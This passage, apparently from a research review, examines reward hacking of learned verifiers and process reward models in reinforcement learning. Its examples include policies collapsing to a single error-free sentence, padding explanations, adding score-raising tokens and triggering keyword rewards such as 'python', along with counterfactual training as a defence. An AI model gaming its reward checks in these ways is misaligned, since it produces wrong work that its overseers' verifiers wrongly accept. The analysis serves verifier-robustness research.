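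Xu and colleagues infer that reward models check whether a solution is coherent and give little weight to whether it solves the problem. The first claim is well supported, but the second is too strong. A human marker could also find many errors without seeing the question, since a botched division is wrong whatever the problem was, and solutions often restate the facts they use. The result with wrong questions is even some evidence that the Llama verifiers take the question into account. When every candidate answers some other question, none deserves a high score, so a perfect verifier would have no basis for choosing among them. Its accuracy would be about the same as with no verifier, and the Llama models' accuracy was roughly at that level.

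Even so, a verifier that relies mainly on internal coherence is vulnerable to a coherent solution to a different problem. Rahman and colleagues' policy exploited this weakness by appending matrix problems.

### Rewording and corrupting solutions

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested PRMs under three increasing levels of pressure: edited solutions, a direct search for text that raises the score, and reinforcement learning. They used two Skywork PRMs, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues' Qwen PRM. A Skywork PRM estimates the chance of success after each step, so they used its score for the last step as the solution's score. The Qwen PRM looks for the first error, so they used its lowest step score.

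GPT-4o produced the edited solutions by making eight kinds of change to problems and solutions from ProcessBench. Some kept the meaning, such as rephrasing a step or adding redundant words, while others broke the logic or the link between solution and question. The researchers checked the edits automatically and reviewed the pairs with large score changes by hand. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the two 7-billion-parameter models.

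| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Made terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Question replaced by an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Rewording had little effect on either model's scores, with no average change above 0.04. When the logic was broken, the Qwen PRM strongly penalized solutions whose numbers no longer matched the question and usually penalized inserted assumptions. The Skywork PRM's scores changed less in both cases.

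The paper is inconsistent about how the two PRMs respond to unrelated questions. Its text says the Skywork PRM reliably penalizes them, typically by about 0.8, while the Qwen PRM largely fails to detect them. But the averages show a larger drop for the Qwen PRM, so it is unclear which model penalizes this edit more. A figure caption also says the Qwen PRM misses inserted assumptions, although these lowered a solution's score by 0.78 on average.

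An average can also obscure the cases that matter most for training. Tiwari and colleagues report that when an assumption was inserted, the Qwen PRM tended either to lower the score by a full point or to leave it almost unchanged. If every case fit one of these two patterns, an average change of −0.78 would mean that 22% of the corrupted solutions kept their scores. Some of those scores may be defensible. In the paper's example, the inserted text assumes without justification that two numbers are greater than 20, which need not make the answer wrong.

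Other verifiers do react to wording, and in different directions. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, lengthened solution steps without changing their content, either by duplicating text or by having a language model rewrite them more wordily, and found that a PRM's scores consistently rose. *LUCID* (2026) reports the opposite tendency in GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI did not train specifically as a verifier. It underestimated how often steps were correct by about 30 percentage points for steps longer than 200 characters, and by 7 to 10 points for shorter ones. The *LUCID* result is a correlation, and long steps also tend to come late in a solution, where GPT-5-mini was harsher anyway. Developers would have to measure such preferences for each verifier they use.

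### Searching for text that raises the score

Tiwari and colleagues next used the PRMs' own gradients to search for a short sequence of tokens that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. This requires access to a verifier's internals, which a policy in training doesn't have. They ran the search on eight wrong solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, then added the tokens it found to eight wrong solutions from the 2025 AIME. The table gives average scores for sequences of 100 tokens.

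| PRM | 2024, before | 2024, after | 2025, before | 2025, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The small Skywork model gave wrong solutions nearly full marks, even on problems not used in the search. The added text was mostly formatting and connecting words such as "therefore", so this verifier seems to have learned to treat proof-like wording as evidence of a proof.

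The search failed on the Qwen PRM. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to scoring each solution by its worst step, since text that improves one step's score leaves a bad step elsewhere in place. Shihab and Afrin (2026) offer some support in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*. They padded wrong solutions with extra checking steps and found 44 exploits of the same PRM when they averaged its step scores, but only one when they took the lowest score.

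However, the Qwen PRM's score on the 2024 solutions ended below its starting point, so the search did not find the highest-scoring text available. This shows that the method struggled with the Qwen PRM, but not that high-scoring text doesn't exist. Eight solutions is also a very small sample. The Qwen PRM's starting average was 0.66 on one set of wrong solutions and 0.29 on the other, a larger difference than any change the search produced in its score.

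### Training a policy on the scores

For the last test, Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the 2024 AIME problems. One run used the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM as the reward, and another used the Qwen PRM.

In the Skywork run, the policy learned to write elaborate solutions that were wrong. The reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3 to 4%.

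In the Qwen run, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no error, so its lowest step score is high, and under this scoring rule any further reasoning step could only lower the reward. When every sample in a group is this sentence, the rewards are equal, so every GRPO advantage is zero and the verifier's score no longer changes the policy.

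This collapse could have happened even if the Qwen PRM had learned no shortcut, because a perfect detector of wrong steps would also find nothing wrong with the sentence. The fault lies in treating a response with no wrong steps as one that solves the problem. A rule like Rahman and colleagues', which gives no reward without a boxed answer, would have blocked this exploit, but Tiwari and colleagues did not test what the policy would have done next.

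### How much of the reward was style?

The Skywork run shows more about what a verifier learns, because its policy did write full solutions. To separate style from content, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. If the reward had depended only on content, rephrasing should not have changed it.

The original policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average, and the trained policy's scored 0.641. After rephrasing, the trained policy's solutions scored 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was therefore

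$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx 0.43$$

The paper attributes this 43% to style and the other 57% to content. Accuracy on the training problems hardly changed, so the content share isn't evidence of better reasoning. Much of it probably came from wrong mathematics that the verifier scored highly regardless of wording, such as longer derivations or more ambitious methods.

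The 43% is also less certain than it looks, because Tiwari and colleagues don't report how rephrasing changes the same verifier's scores for the original policy's solutions. If rephrasing lowered those scores too, part of the 0.169 would be a general effect of rephrasing, unrelated to anything the policy learned. The missing figure can't be taken from the edited-solution test, because that test used the larger Skywork model.

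### Why passing the edited-solution test was not enough

The Qwen PRM is the only one that Tiwari and colleagues tested with both edited solutions and reinforcement learning. Its scores barely changed when solutions were reworded and fell sharply when numbers were mismatched, as a good verifier's should. The policy still reached the maximum reward without solving a single problem. The edited solutions were all complete attempts at a problem, so they didn't test how the PRM would score the non-attempts that the policy learned to produce. A verifier can therefore be insensitive to style and sensitive to typical errors, and still be easy to exploit.

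The Skywork results suggest another reason. Rephrasing lowered the larger model's scores by only 0.02 on average, but it lowered the smaller model's scores for the trained policy's solutions by 0.169. The difference in model size may explain some of this gap, but selection may too. The edited solutions had ordinary wording, whereas the policy's wording came from many rounds of training that favoured whatever scored highest.

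GRPO can turn a tiny effect of style on scores into a strong training signal, because it divides score differences by their spread within the group. Suppose four solutions are all wrong, but two score 0.10 and two score 0.12 because of their phrasing. Their advantages are −1 and +1, as large as those the answer check gave to wrong and right solutions in the cookie example. To prevent this, style would have to have no effect on the verifier's scores within any group, and a small average effect doesn't guarantee that.

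This mechanism is strongest when the policy can't solve the problems, as was the case here. A 1.5-billion-parameter model almost never answers an AIME problem correctly, so its groups rarely contained a correct solution for the verifier to score above the others. With a stronger policy or easier problems, some groups would contain both correct solutions and stylish wrong ones, and a verifier that ranked the correct ones higher could train the policy towards correctness. Tiwari and colleagues report no run with ground-truth rewards, so it is unclear how much this policy could have learned from a perfect verifier.

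Their conclusion that current PRMs are "fluency detectors" rather than verifiers of reasoning therefore goes beyond the evidence. It rests on two reinforcement-learning runs with one weak policy, and the Qwen PRM's collapse had little to do with fluency. Xu and colleagues found that PRMs pick out correct solutions more often than chance, and Rahman and colleagues' larger policy learned real mathematics from a PRM once format rules had blocked the obvious exploits.

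## Which verifier errors does a policy exploit?

Learned verifiers score many wrong answers too highly, but a policy exploits only some of these errors. A simple model of training with a KL penalty shows what makes an error exploitable.

### A model with three outcomes

Suppose that a policy can respond to a question in three ways. At the start it gives the correct answer with probability 0.3, an exploit with probability 0.0001, and an ordinary wrong answer the rest of the time. The exploit is a wrong response that fools the verifier, which scores it 1.0, compared with 0.9 for the correct answer and 0.5 for an ordinary wrong one. The KL-penalized optimum weights each starting probability by exp(score/β), so the odds of the exploit against the correct answer are

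$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{exploit})}{\pi^*(\text{correct})}=\frac{0.0001}{0.3}\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1.0-0.9}{\beta}\Big)=\frac{e^{0.1/\beta}}{3000}$$

The exploit overtakes the correct answer once β falls below 0.1/ln(3000), or about 0.0125. The table shows the best policy as the penalty weakens.

| β | Correct answer | Exploit | Verifier's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 30.0% | 0.01% | 0.62 |
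| 0.1 | 95.8% | 0.09% | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 99.7% | 0.25% | 0.90 |
| 0.02 | 95.3% | 4.7% | 0.90 |
| 0.0125 | 50.2% | 49.8% | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 12.0% | 88.0% | 0.99 |

Accuracy rises almost to 100% and then collapses, while the verifier's average score never falls. Gao and colleagues measured this same pattern, and here a single rare error is enough to produce it.

In general, the takeover happens at

$$\beta^*=\frac{\Delta}{\ln(p_c/p_e)}$$

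where Δ is the exploit's score minus the correct answer's score, and $p_c$ and $p_e$ are their starting probabilities. If better training cuts Δ from 0.1 to 0.02, the threshold drops to about 0.0025. That postpones the takeover, because developers can make the penalty five times weaker before it happens, but it doesn't prevent it. Only a Δ of zero or less does. At zero the odds stay at 1 to 3,000 however weak the penalty becomes, and below zero they shrink. The improvement can come from either side, since raising the correct answer's score to 0.98 reduces Δ as much as lowering the exploit's score to 0.92.

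Making the exploit rarer helps much less, because the β at which it takes over depends on the starting probabilities only through a logarithm. An exploit that is a hundred times rarer takes over at a β of 0.0079 instead of 0.0125. Reducing that β fivefold through rarity alone would require a starting probability of about one in 10¹⁸.

The model assumes that training reaches the best possible policy. A real policy has to sample an exploit before training can reinforce it, so a very rare exploit may never appear. But one that initially appears in one in 10,000 solutions would occur about 450 times in the 4.5 million solutions of Huang and colleagues' xVerify run. That run had no KL penalty, so only its length limited how far the policy could move.

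### Training against an exact true reward

To test which errors do harm, researchers need to know the true reward of every response. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can compute that reward. The task concerns gates, which are short lists of rules that allow or block an AI agent's use of a tool. The rules use ten features of the request, such as the user's role and whether the data includes passwords. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so the program can check them all.

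The policy sees a gate's decision and writes a few sentences explaining it. A set of features is a sufficient reason if fixing their values guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and it is minimal if no feature can be dropped. The true reward is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. In one example, an explanation cited eight features, only three of which belonged to a minimal reason. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so its F1 score was 0.55.

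Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven kinds of degraded verifier, each with one flaw. Before training, they scored a set of prepared explanations with each verifier and measured two things. The first, selection error, is the probability that the verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two explanations with different true rewards, with tied scores counting as half. The second is the average of the verifier's score minus the true reward, which is positive if the verifier is optimistic and negative if it is pessimistic.

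They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model against each verifier for 150 steps. Its true reward on gates it had not seen in training started at 0.731. Where the table gives two final values, each comes from a separate run.

| Flaw in the verifier | Selection error | Score minus true reward | Final true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (exact reward) | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | Improvement |
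| Sufficiency: accepts any set of features that guarantees the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| Recall only: ignores precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | Padding |
| Outcome only: checks just the word for the decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | Starvation |
| Noise: misreads 5% of features | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | Dilution |
| Noise: misreads 15% of features | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | Dilution |
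| Noise: misreads 30% of features | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | Dilution |
| Coarse categories: confuses related features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | No harm |
| Outdated rules: lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | No harm |
| Language-model judge: reads which features the text cites | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | No harm |

The two padding cases are clear reward hacking. Under the sufficiency verifier, the policy learned to cite almost every feature, because a long enough list guarantees the decision. In the first run, the verifier's reward ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The explanations became slightly shorter as they cited more features, so checking length would not have revealed the exploit.

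The outcome-only verifier had the highest selection error but did less damage. Almost every explanation named the right decision, so in 137 of the 150 steps the scores within each group were equal and the policy wasn't updated. Equal scores also stopped the updates when Tiwari and colleagues' policy settled on a single empty sentence. Training with the noisy verifier also lowered the true reward, but the verifier's own score fell even further, so the policy wasn't exploiting it.

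The harmless verifiers often gave the wrong score but mostly ranked explanations correctly, and GRPO-style training uses the ranking. The single run with a language-model judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku, ended at 0.865, close to the exact reward's average of 0.871. The judge had an easy task because it only identified the cited features, and the program then computed whether they mattered. The result is therefore weak evidence about a verifier that has to judge the reasoning itself.

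### Optimism and selection error

Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's damage as the true reward lost relative to the exact reward. They fitted a line relating this damage to the verifier's selection error multiplied by the share of steps that produced an update. The line was 2.3 times steeper for optimistic verifiers than for pessimistic ones (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). They explain that an optimistic verifier rewards a bad behaviour that the policy can move towards, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes good examples.

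Weighting by updates matters a great deal here. The sufficiency verifier and the 15% noise had similar selection errors and caused similar total damage (0.204 and 0.232 for sufficiency, 0.193 and 0.223 for noise). Sufficiency counts as worse in the fit because it caused this damage with updates on only 55 to 66% of steps. In this first set of runs, optimism increased the harm per update but hardly changed the harm per run.

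The replication supports the asymmetry more directly. Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training code in another framework and used two model families. At the same settings as the original runs, sufficiency lowered performance by 0.083 and 0.093, while 15% noise lowered it by only 0.018 and 0.012. The recall-only verifier lowered it by 0.122. The slope was again steeper for optimistic errors, by a factor of 3.2, although the interval of 1.0 to 10.5 is too wide to confirm the size of the difference.

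The size of the drop in true reward did not replicate. Sufficiency reduced the true reward in all ten new comparisons, and by more than two standard errors in seven, but the drop ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 originally. The number of trained parameters and the numerical precision did not explain the difference. The policy's starting ability affected whether the exploit appeared. One model lost almost nothing at first, but lost 0.087 after extra fine-tuning improved it at the task. Selection error and optimism can therefore help predict which verifiers will do harm, but not how much.

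Like any fixed test, they can also miss exploits. They covered padding only because the prepared explanations included some that cited every feature.

### Random errors

Random errors are less dangerous because they give no particular response a lasting advantage. Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a correct one with probability $\rho^-$, whatever the response looks like. As Gupta and Joshi show, its average reward is then

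$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r\mid r^*]=\rho^+ + J\,r^*,\qquad J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

where $r^*$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the group's average removes $\rho^+$, and only the difference J remains. If a verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, J is 0.6. Correct answers still earn more on average, 0.9 against 0.3, so the policy learns in the right direction from a weaker signal. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts slower learning when J is positive and stagnation or decline when it is zero or negative. The paper also finds that false positives often cost more than false negatives at the same J.

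Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested random errors on short Python problems with three unit tests each. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of sampled programs. This turns each reward $r_i$ into $1-r_i$ and changes the sign of every advantage. If a group is reversed with probability $p$, the expected advantage is $(1-p)A_i-pA_i=(1-2p)A_i$, so with $p = 0.2$ it keeps its sign and 60% of its size.

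An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy trained on clean rewards passed 89.0% of the tests late in training. With reversals in up to 20% of groups, the pass rate stayed within one point of that, and at 30% it was two points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, with a 95% interval at 20% that runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Corrupting 10% of individual programs' results lowered the pass rate by about two to three points, more than reversing 10% of whole groups did, because such errors can put a bad program above a good one in the same group.

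These errors changed each time a problem came up in training, so the policy could not learn to trigger them. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that such errors leave out persistent blind spots. They also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy ended at 86.9%. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% and fell to 65.2% while the judge's reward kept rising. The policy ended over 20 points lower with the small judge, a far larger drop than from reversing 30% of groups at random. This pattern is what reward hacking would produce, but they ran each judge only once and did not identify an exploit.

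### Errors that a policy can trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted random and systematic errors in an exact checker. They used it to train two policies, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table shows the policies' accuracy on 500 new sums after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
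| Policy before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

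Random errors and systematic rejections mostly slowed learning, although the loss can be substantial when training ends after a fixed number of steps, as with OLMo's 80.0%. A policy can learn to avoid whatever causes a false rejection. When the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving.

The keywords "Certainly" and "python" had different effects because they came with different behaviour. A response that begins with "Certainly" usually solves the sum in the ordinary way. The policy learned to use the word and stopped improving once nearly every response earned a reward. A response containing "python" tends to include code and an invented result instead of a calculation, so rewarding the word trained the policy to stop calculating.

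Egashira and colleagues measured a trigger's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that the exact checker would give to responses containing the trigger. They trained a separate policy for each of about 60 three-word phrases.

| Phrase that earns a reward | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
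| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that accompany correct work produced a plateau. A common phrase that accompanies bad work caused a collapse, in which the policy repeated its instructions over and over. The rarer phrase "let me verify" did no harm, because the policy learned to solve the sums without it. Every phrase appeared in at least 5% of responses, much more often than the exploit in the three-outcome model, so the experiment doesn't show how often a policy finds an exploit that starts out in one in 10,000 responses.

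Other tests confirm that the policy has to be able to produce the trigger. An instruction-tuned model never wrote "python", so that error did not affect it. Accepting every response within a certain length range mostly just slowed training, since the policy had trouble hitting the range. The overall error rate was a poor guide to how well training would go. When Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses on only one side of the correct value instead of both, it made fewer errors at the start, but training went worse.

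### When a wrong answer ties with a correct one

The "python" result seems to conflict with the three-outcome model. The checker gives 1 to both correct answers and any response with the keyword, so Δ is zero and the exploit should never become more common relative to correct answers. More generally, *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) states that with a yes-or-no verifier, the KL-penalized optimum keeps the same proportion of wrong responses among those the verifier accepts on each question.

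But that optimum assumes that the policy can keep its successful attempts and drop its failed ones, which it can't do reliably early in training. An honest attempt at a sum succeeded about one time in five, while a response with "python" always earned the reward, so the exploit had a large advantage as a strategy. This also helps explain why the policy stopped exploiting "python" when the checker accepted it only half the time, since an honest approach could eventually earn more than that.

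Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive when wrong responses gain ground under a yes-or-no verifier that accepts every correct answer. They divide responses into correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N), and let q be the share of accepted responses that are errors. For each group, $\bar s$ is the direction in which the policy's parameters would have to move to make that group more probable fastest. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, q grows when

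$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)^\top(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)\;+\;q\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2\;>\;0$$

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. The second grows with q, because errors that are already common contribute more to each update. If each outcome in the three-outcome model has its own adjustable parameter, the first term is −1 and the second is 2q, so errors increase relative to correct answers only if they already make up more than half of the accepted responses. An exploit with a starting probability of 0.0001 would become rarer relative to correct answers. Language models use the same parameters for many responses, so the first term can be less negative, or positive, and errors can grow from a smaller share. In Moya and colleagues' simulations, correctness rose throughout when errors began as 10%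 of accepted responses, rose and then fell when they began as 30%, and fell from the start when they began as 50%.

The researchers then tested Qwen2-0.5B, a language model, on replacing digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the result, and each question included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the responses on test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made the exploit easy to find by first fine-tuning the model on as many examples of it as of correct answers.

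Moya and colleagues also prove that a monitor can't detect this kind of failure from the verifier's verdicts alone. If the accepted errors had been correct answers, the verifier would have returned the same rewards and training would have produced the same record, so a monitor needs extra information about correctness to distinguish the two cases. When the researchers checked a quarter of the accepted responses and added an update that pushed against the errors they found, the model reached 95.2% correctness.

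### Errors that many questions share

Shared parameters can also suppress an error. Li and colleagues trained a very small model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted the correct product and one wrong number for each problem. They varied how many problems had the same wrong number but kept the verifier's error rate constant. At the start, about 13% of the accepted responses were wrong.

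When the verifier accepted each wrong number on only one problem, training reduced that share to 2.5%. Training on the 63 problems where the verifier rejected the number lowered its probability, and because the problems shared parameters, the probability also fell on the one problem where the number was rewarded. When the verifier accepted the same wrong number on all 64 problems, the share ended at 16% on average, with wide variation between runs, and at a higher learning rate it rose by 60 points. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the share no longer depended on how many problems had the same accepted wrong number.

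This makes some corrections to a verifier more valuable than others. Li and colleagues compared removing an error that recurred in every problem with removing the same number of scattered errors. Final accuracy was 98.7% with the recurring error removed and 90.9% with the scattered errors removed, and the gap grew to 38 points at the higher learning rate. A fixed test that counted errors would have given both corrected verifiers the same score.

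The result may explain why flawed unit tests can be fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) followed policies trained on programming tests that let some incorrect programs pass. The share of these false positives did not grow in any of three model families. The paper's explanation is that the tests still separated good programs from bad ones on average, so J was positive. Li and colleagues suggest another reason, which they have not tested on these models: each test suite has its own gaps, and no single trick works on many problems. By contrast, the brace and the random characters that fooled Huang and colleagues' verifier could work on many questions.

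### Reconciling the evidence

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it. This explains much of the apparent disagreement over whether imperfect verifiers are good enough. In Plesner and colleagues' main experiment, no response could reliably trigger the verifier's errors, whereas the collapse that Egashira and colleagues reported came from an error that one word triggered every time.

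Some errors fall between these cases. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers replaced reference answers with a model's own wrong answers. Each error applied to only one question, so the policy could not exploit it on others, but the same wrong answer earned a reward every time. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong.

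Random errors sometimes do serious harm. In another study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although J was still 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so the usual tolerance of random errors may be partly specific to Qwen models.

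Chance also affects whether a policy finds an exploit. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers trained a policy against a yes-or-no language-model judge ten times, changing only the random seed. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers. A single run without a collapse is therefore weak evidence that the verifier has no exploit the policy could find.

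## How does counterfactual training change a verifier?

Counterfactual training is meant to keep a verifier from learning shortcuts. The verifier is trained on pairs of examples that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one chosen property, such as a single wrong step. If both examples have the same length, tone and layout but different labels, none of those features can explain why the labels differ.

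### Edits that flip the label

The technique comes from text classification. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit film reviews to reverse their sentiment. The workers had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One edit changed "worst" to "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

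In the original reviews, "horror" was associated with negative verdicts and "romantic" with positive ones. The editors had no reason to change either word when they reversed a review's verdict. A horror film's review therefore appeared once with each label in the combined data, and "horror" no longer predicted the verdict.

A small neural network trained on about 1,700 original reviews classified 79.3% of new original reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of edited ones. After training on both kinds, it scored 81.5% on original reviews and 92.0% on edited ones. Training on twice as many original reviews instead raised its accuracy on edited reviews only to 59.6%, so the gain didn't come from the extra data alone. The edited test reviews favour a network that has seen similar edits, but the network also did better on Amazon product reviews, scoring 82.7% against 65.9% with the same amount of ordinary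 data. BERT, a larger model already trained on a large amount of other text, gained less on the Amazon reviews, scoring 85.1% against 80.0%.

### Edits teach only what they change

In natural language inference, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that counterfactually edited examples helped no more than a similar number of ordinary ones, and could make models less robust to difficult test cases.

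Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offered an explanation based on a simple linear model. Suppose that the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and that each example has two reliable features, $x_{r1}$ and $x_{r2}$, and a shortcut, $x_s$. The average value of $x_{r1}$ is $y\mu_{r1}$, and the other features follow the label in the same way. An editor flips the label by changing only the first reliable feature:

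$$(x_{r1},\,x_{r2},\,x_s,\,y)\;\longrightarrow\;(x_{r1}-2y\mu_{r1},\;x_{r2},\;x_s,\;-y)$$

In the combined data, $x_s$ no longer has a connection with the label, so the model learns to ignore it, as intended. But the same is true of $x_{r2}$, so the model also learns to ignore a feature it needs. Joshi and He prove that if the edited features carry too little of the reliable information, the model is less accurate than it would have been without the edits.

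Joshi and He found the same effect in real data after sorting human edits by type. A language model trained on edits that inserted words scored 79.3% on new examples of that type. It scored 55.0% on edits that added or removed a negation, compared with 69.3% for a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Models trained on more types of edit did better on a different dataset. They also found that the human edits strengthened two existing shortcuts, including the reliance on shared words that McCoy and colleagues had exposed.

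By the same reasoning, a verifier trained on thousands of pairs in which one solution contains a division error could become better at arithmetic and worse at noticing that a solution answers the wrong question. Both solutions in each pair answer the right question, so checking for this never helps to tell them apart.

### How Crome builds its pairs

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) applied counterfactual training to reward models in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, using a method called Crome. They started with UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 preferences between pairs of responses to general requests.

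First, a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, lists five attributes that should determine the quality of an answer to a given question. When a user asked for a table of two causes of global warming, the model listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. It included format because the user wanted a table, but for many other questions format would be a shortcut.

Gemini then rewrites answers one attribute at a time, improving the worse answer of a pair or degrading the better one. Each rewrite is meant to leave everything else unchanged. In the training data, each improved answer is ranked above its original and each degraded answer below.

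The last kind of pair is a tie. Srivastava and colleagues place two answers under an unrelated question. In one example, they put two accounts of the themes in a Renaissance comedy under a question about two standards for connecting electronic devices. Neither account answers the question, so the reward model should give them equal scores, even if they differ in length or style.

The researchers discarded new pairs that an ordinary reward model already judged correctly and with confidence. That left a training set about 3.5 times the size of the original. Crome minimizes a loss with two parts:

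$$L=-\sum_{\text{ranked pairs}}\log\sigma(\Delta)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{\text{ties}}-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

Here $\Delta$ is the first answer's score minus the second's, and a ranked pair lists the better answer first. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The researchers set $\lambda$, the weight on ties, to 1. The paper's formula has a minus sign before $\lambda$, which would reward unequal scores in ties and contradict the paper's own description. A ranked pair contributes 0.69 to the loss if the scores are equal and 0.13 if the better answer leads by 2. A tie contributes its minimum, 0.69, if the scores are equal and 1.13 if they differ by 2.

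The ties matter because the first part of the loss depends only on score differences. Suppose a reward model adds a bonus for length and both answers in a ranked pair are equally long. The bonus cancels, so training on the pair doesn't reduce it. Kaushik and colleagues' classifier, by contrast, judged each review separately and was trained to give opposite labels to two reviews that shared the word "horror", so the edits alone discouraged it from relying on the word. Crome's ties provide what training on score differences needs to discourage a shortcut, which is pairs in which the shortcut varies but the quality doesn't.

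### Results on fixed tests

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with a plain reward model, trained only on the original preferences, and with RRM, which adds answers from other questions to the training data. All three started from Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google language model, and judged two responses at a time. The table shows the share of pairs in which each model preferred the better response.

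| Reward model | New UltraFeedback pairs | RewardBench | RewardBench, reasoning part | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 74.6% | 81.2% | 85.9% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 87.3% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 94.4% | 72.7% |

RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning. reWordBench repeats RewardBench's comparisons after changes that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as paraphrases, typos and stray quotation marks. Crome was no better than the others on new pairs from its own training source, but clearly better on both benchmarks. A second version of Crome, which scores each response separately, also led on both benchmarks, but by smaller margins.

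The 2026 conference version of the work rules out some simpler explanations for Crome's results. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave RRM 50% more data to match the cost of Crome's rewriting, but RRM's accuracy on RewardBench didn't change. On RewardBench pairs in which the better response was at least 100 tokens shorter than the worse one, Crome chose correctly 83.2% of the time, compared with 67.7% for RRM and 63.5% for the plain model. This is good evidence that Crome relies less on length, even though nobody had specified length as a shortcut when building the training pairs.

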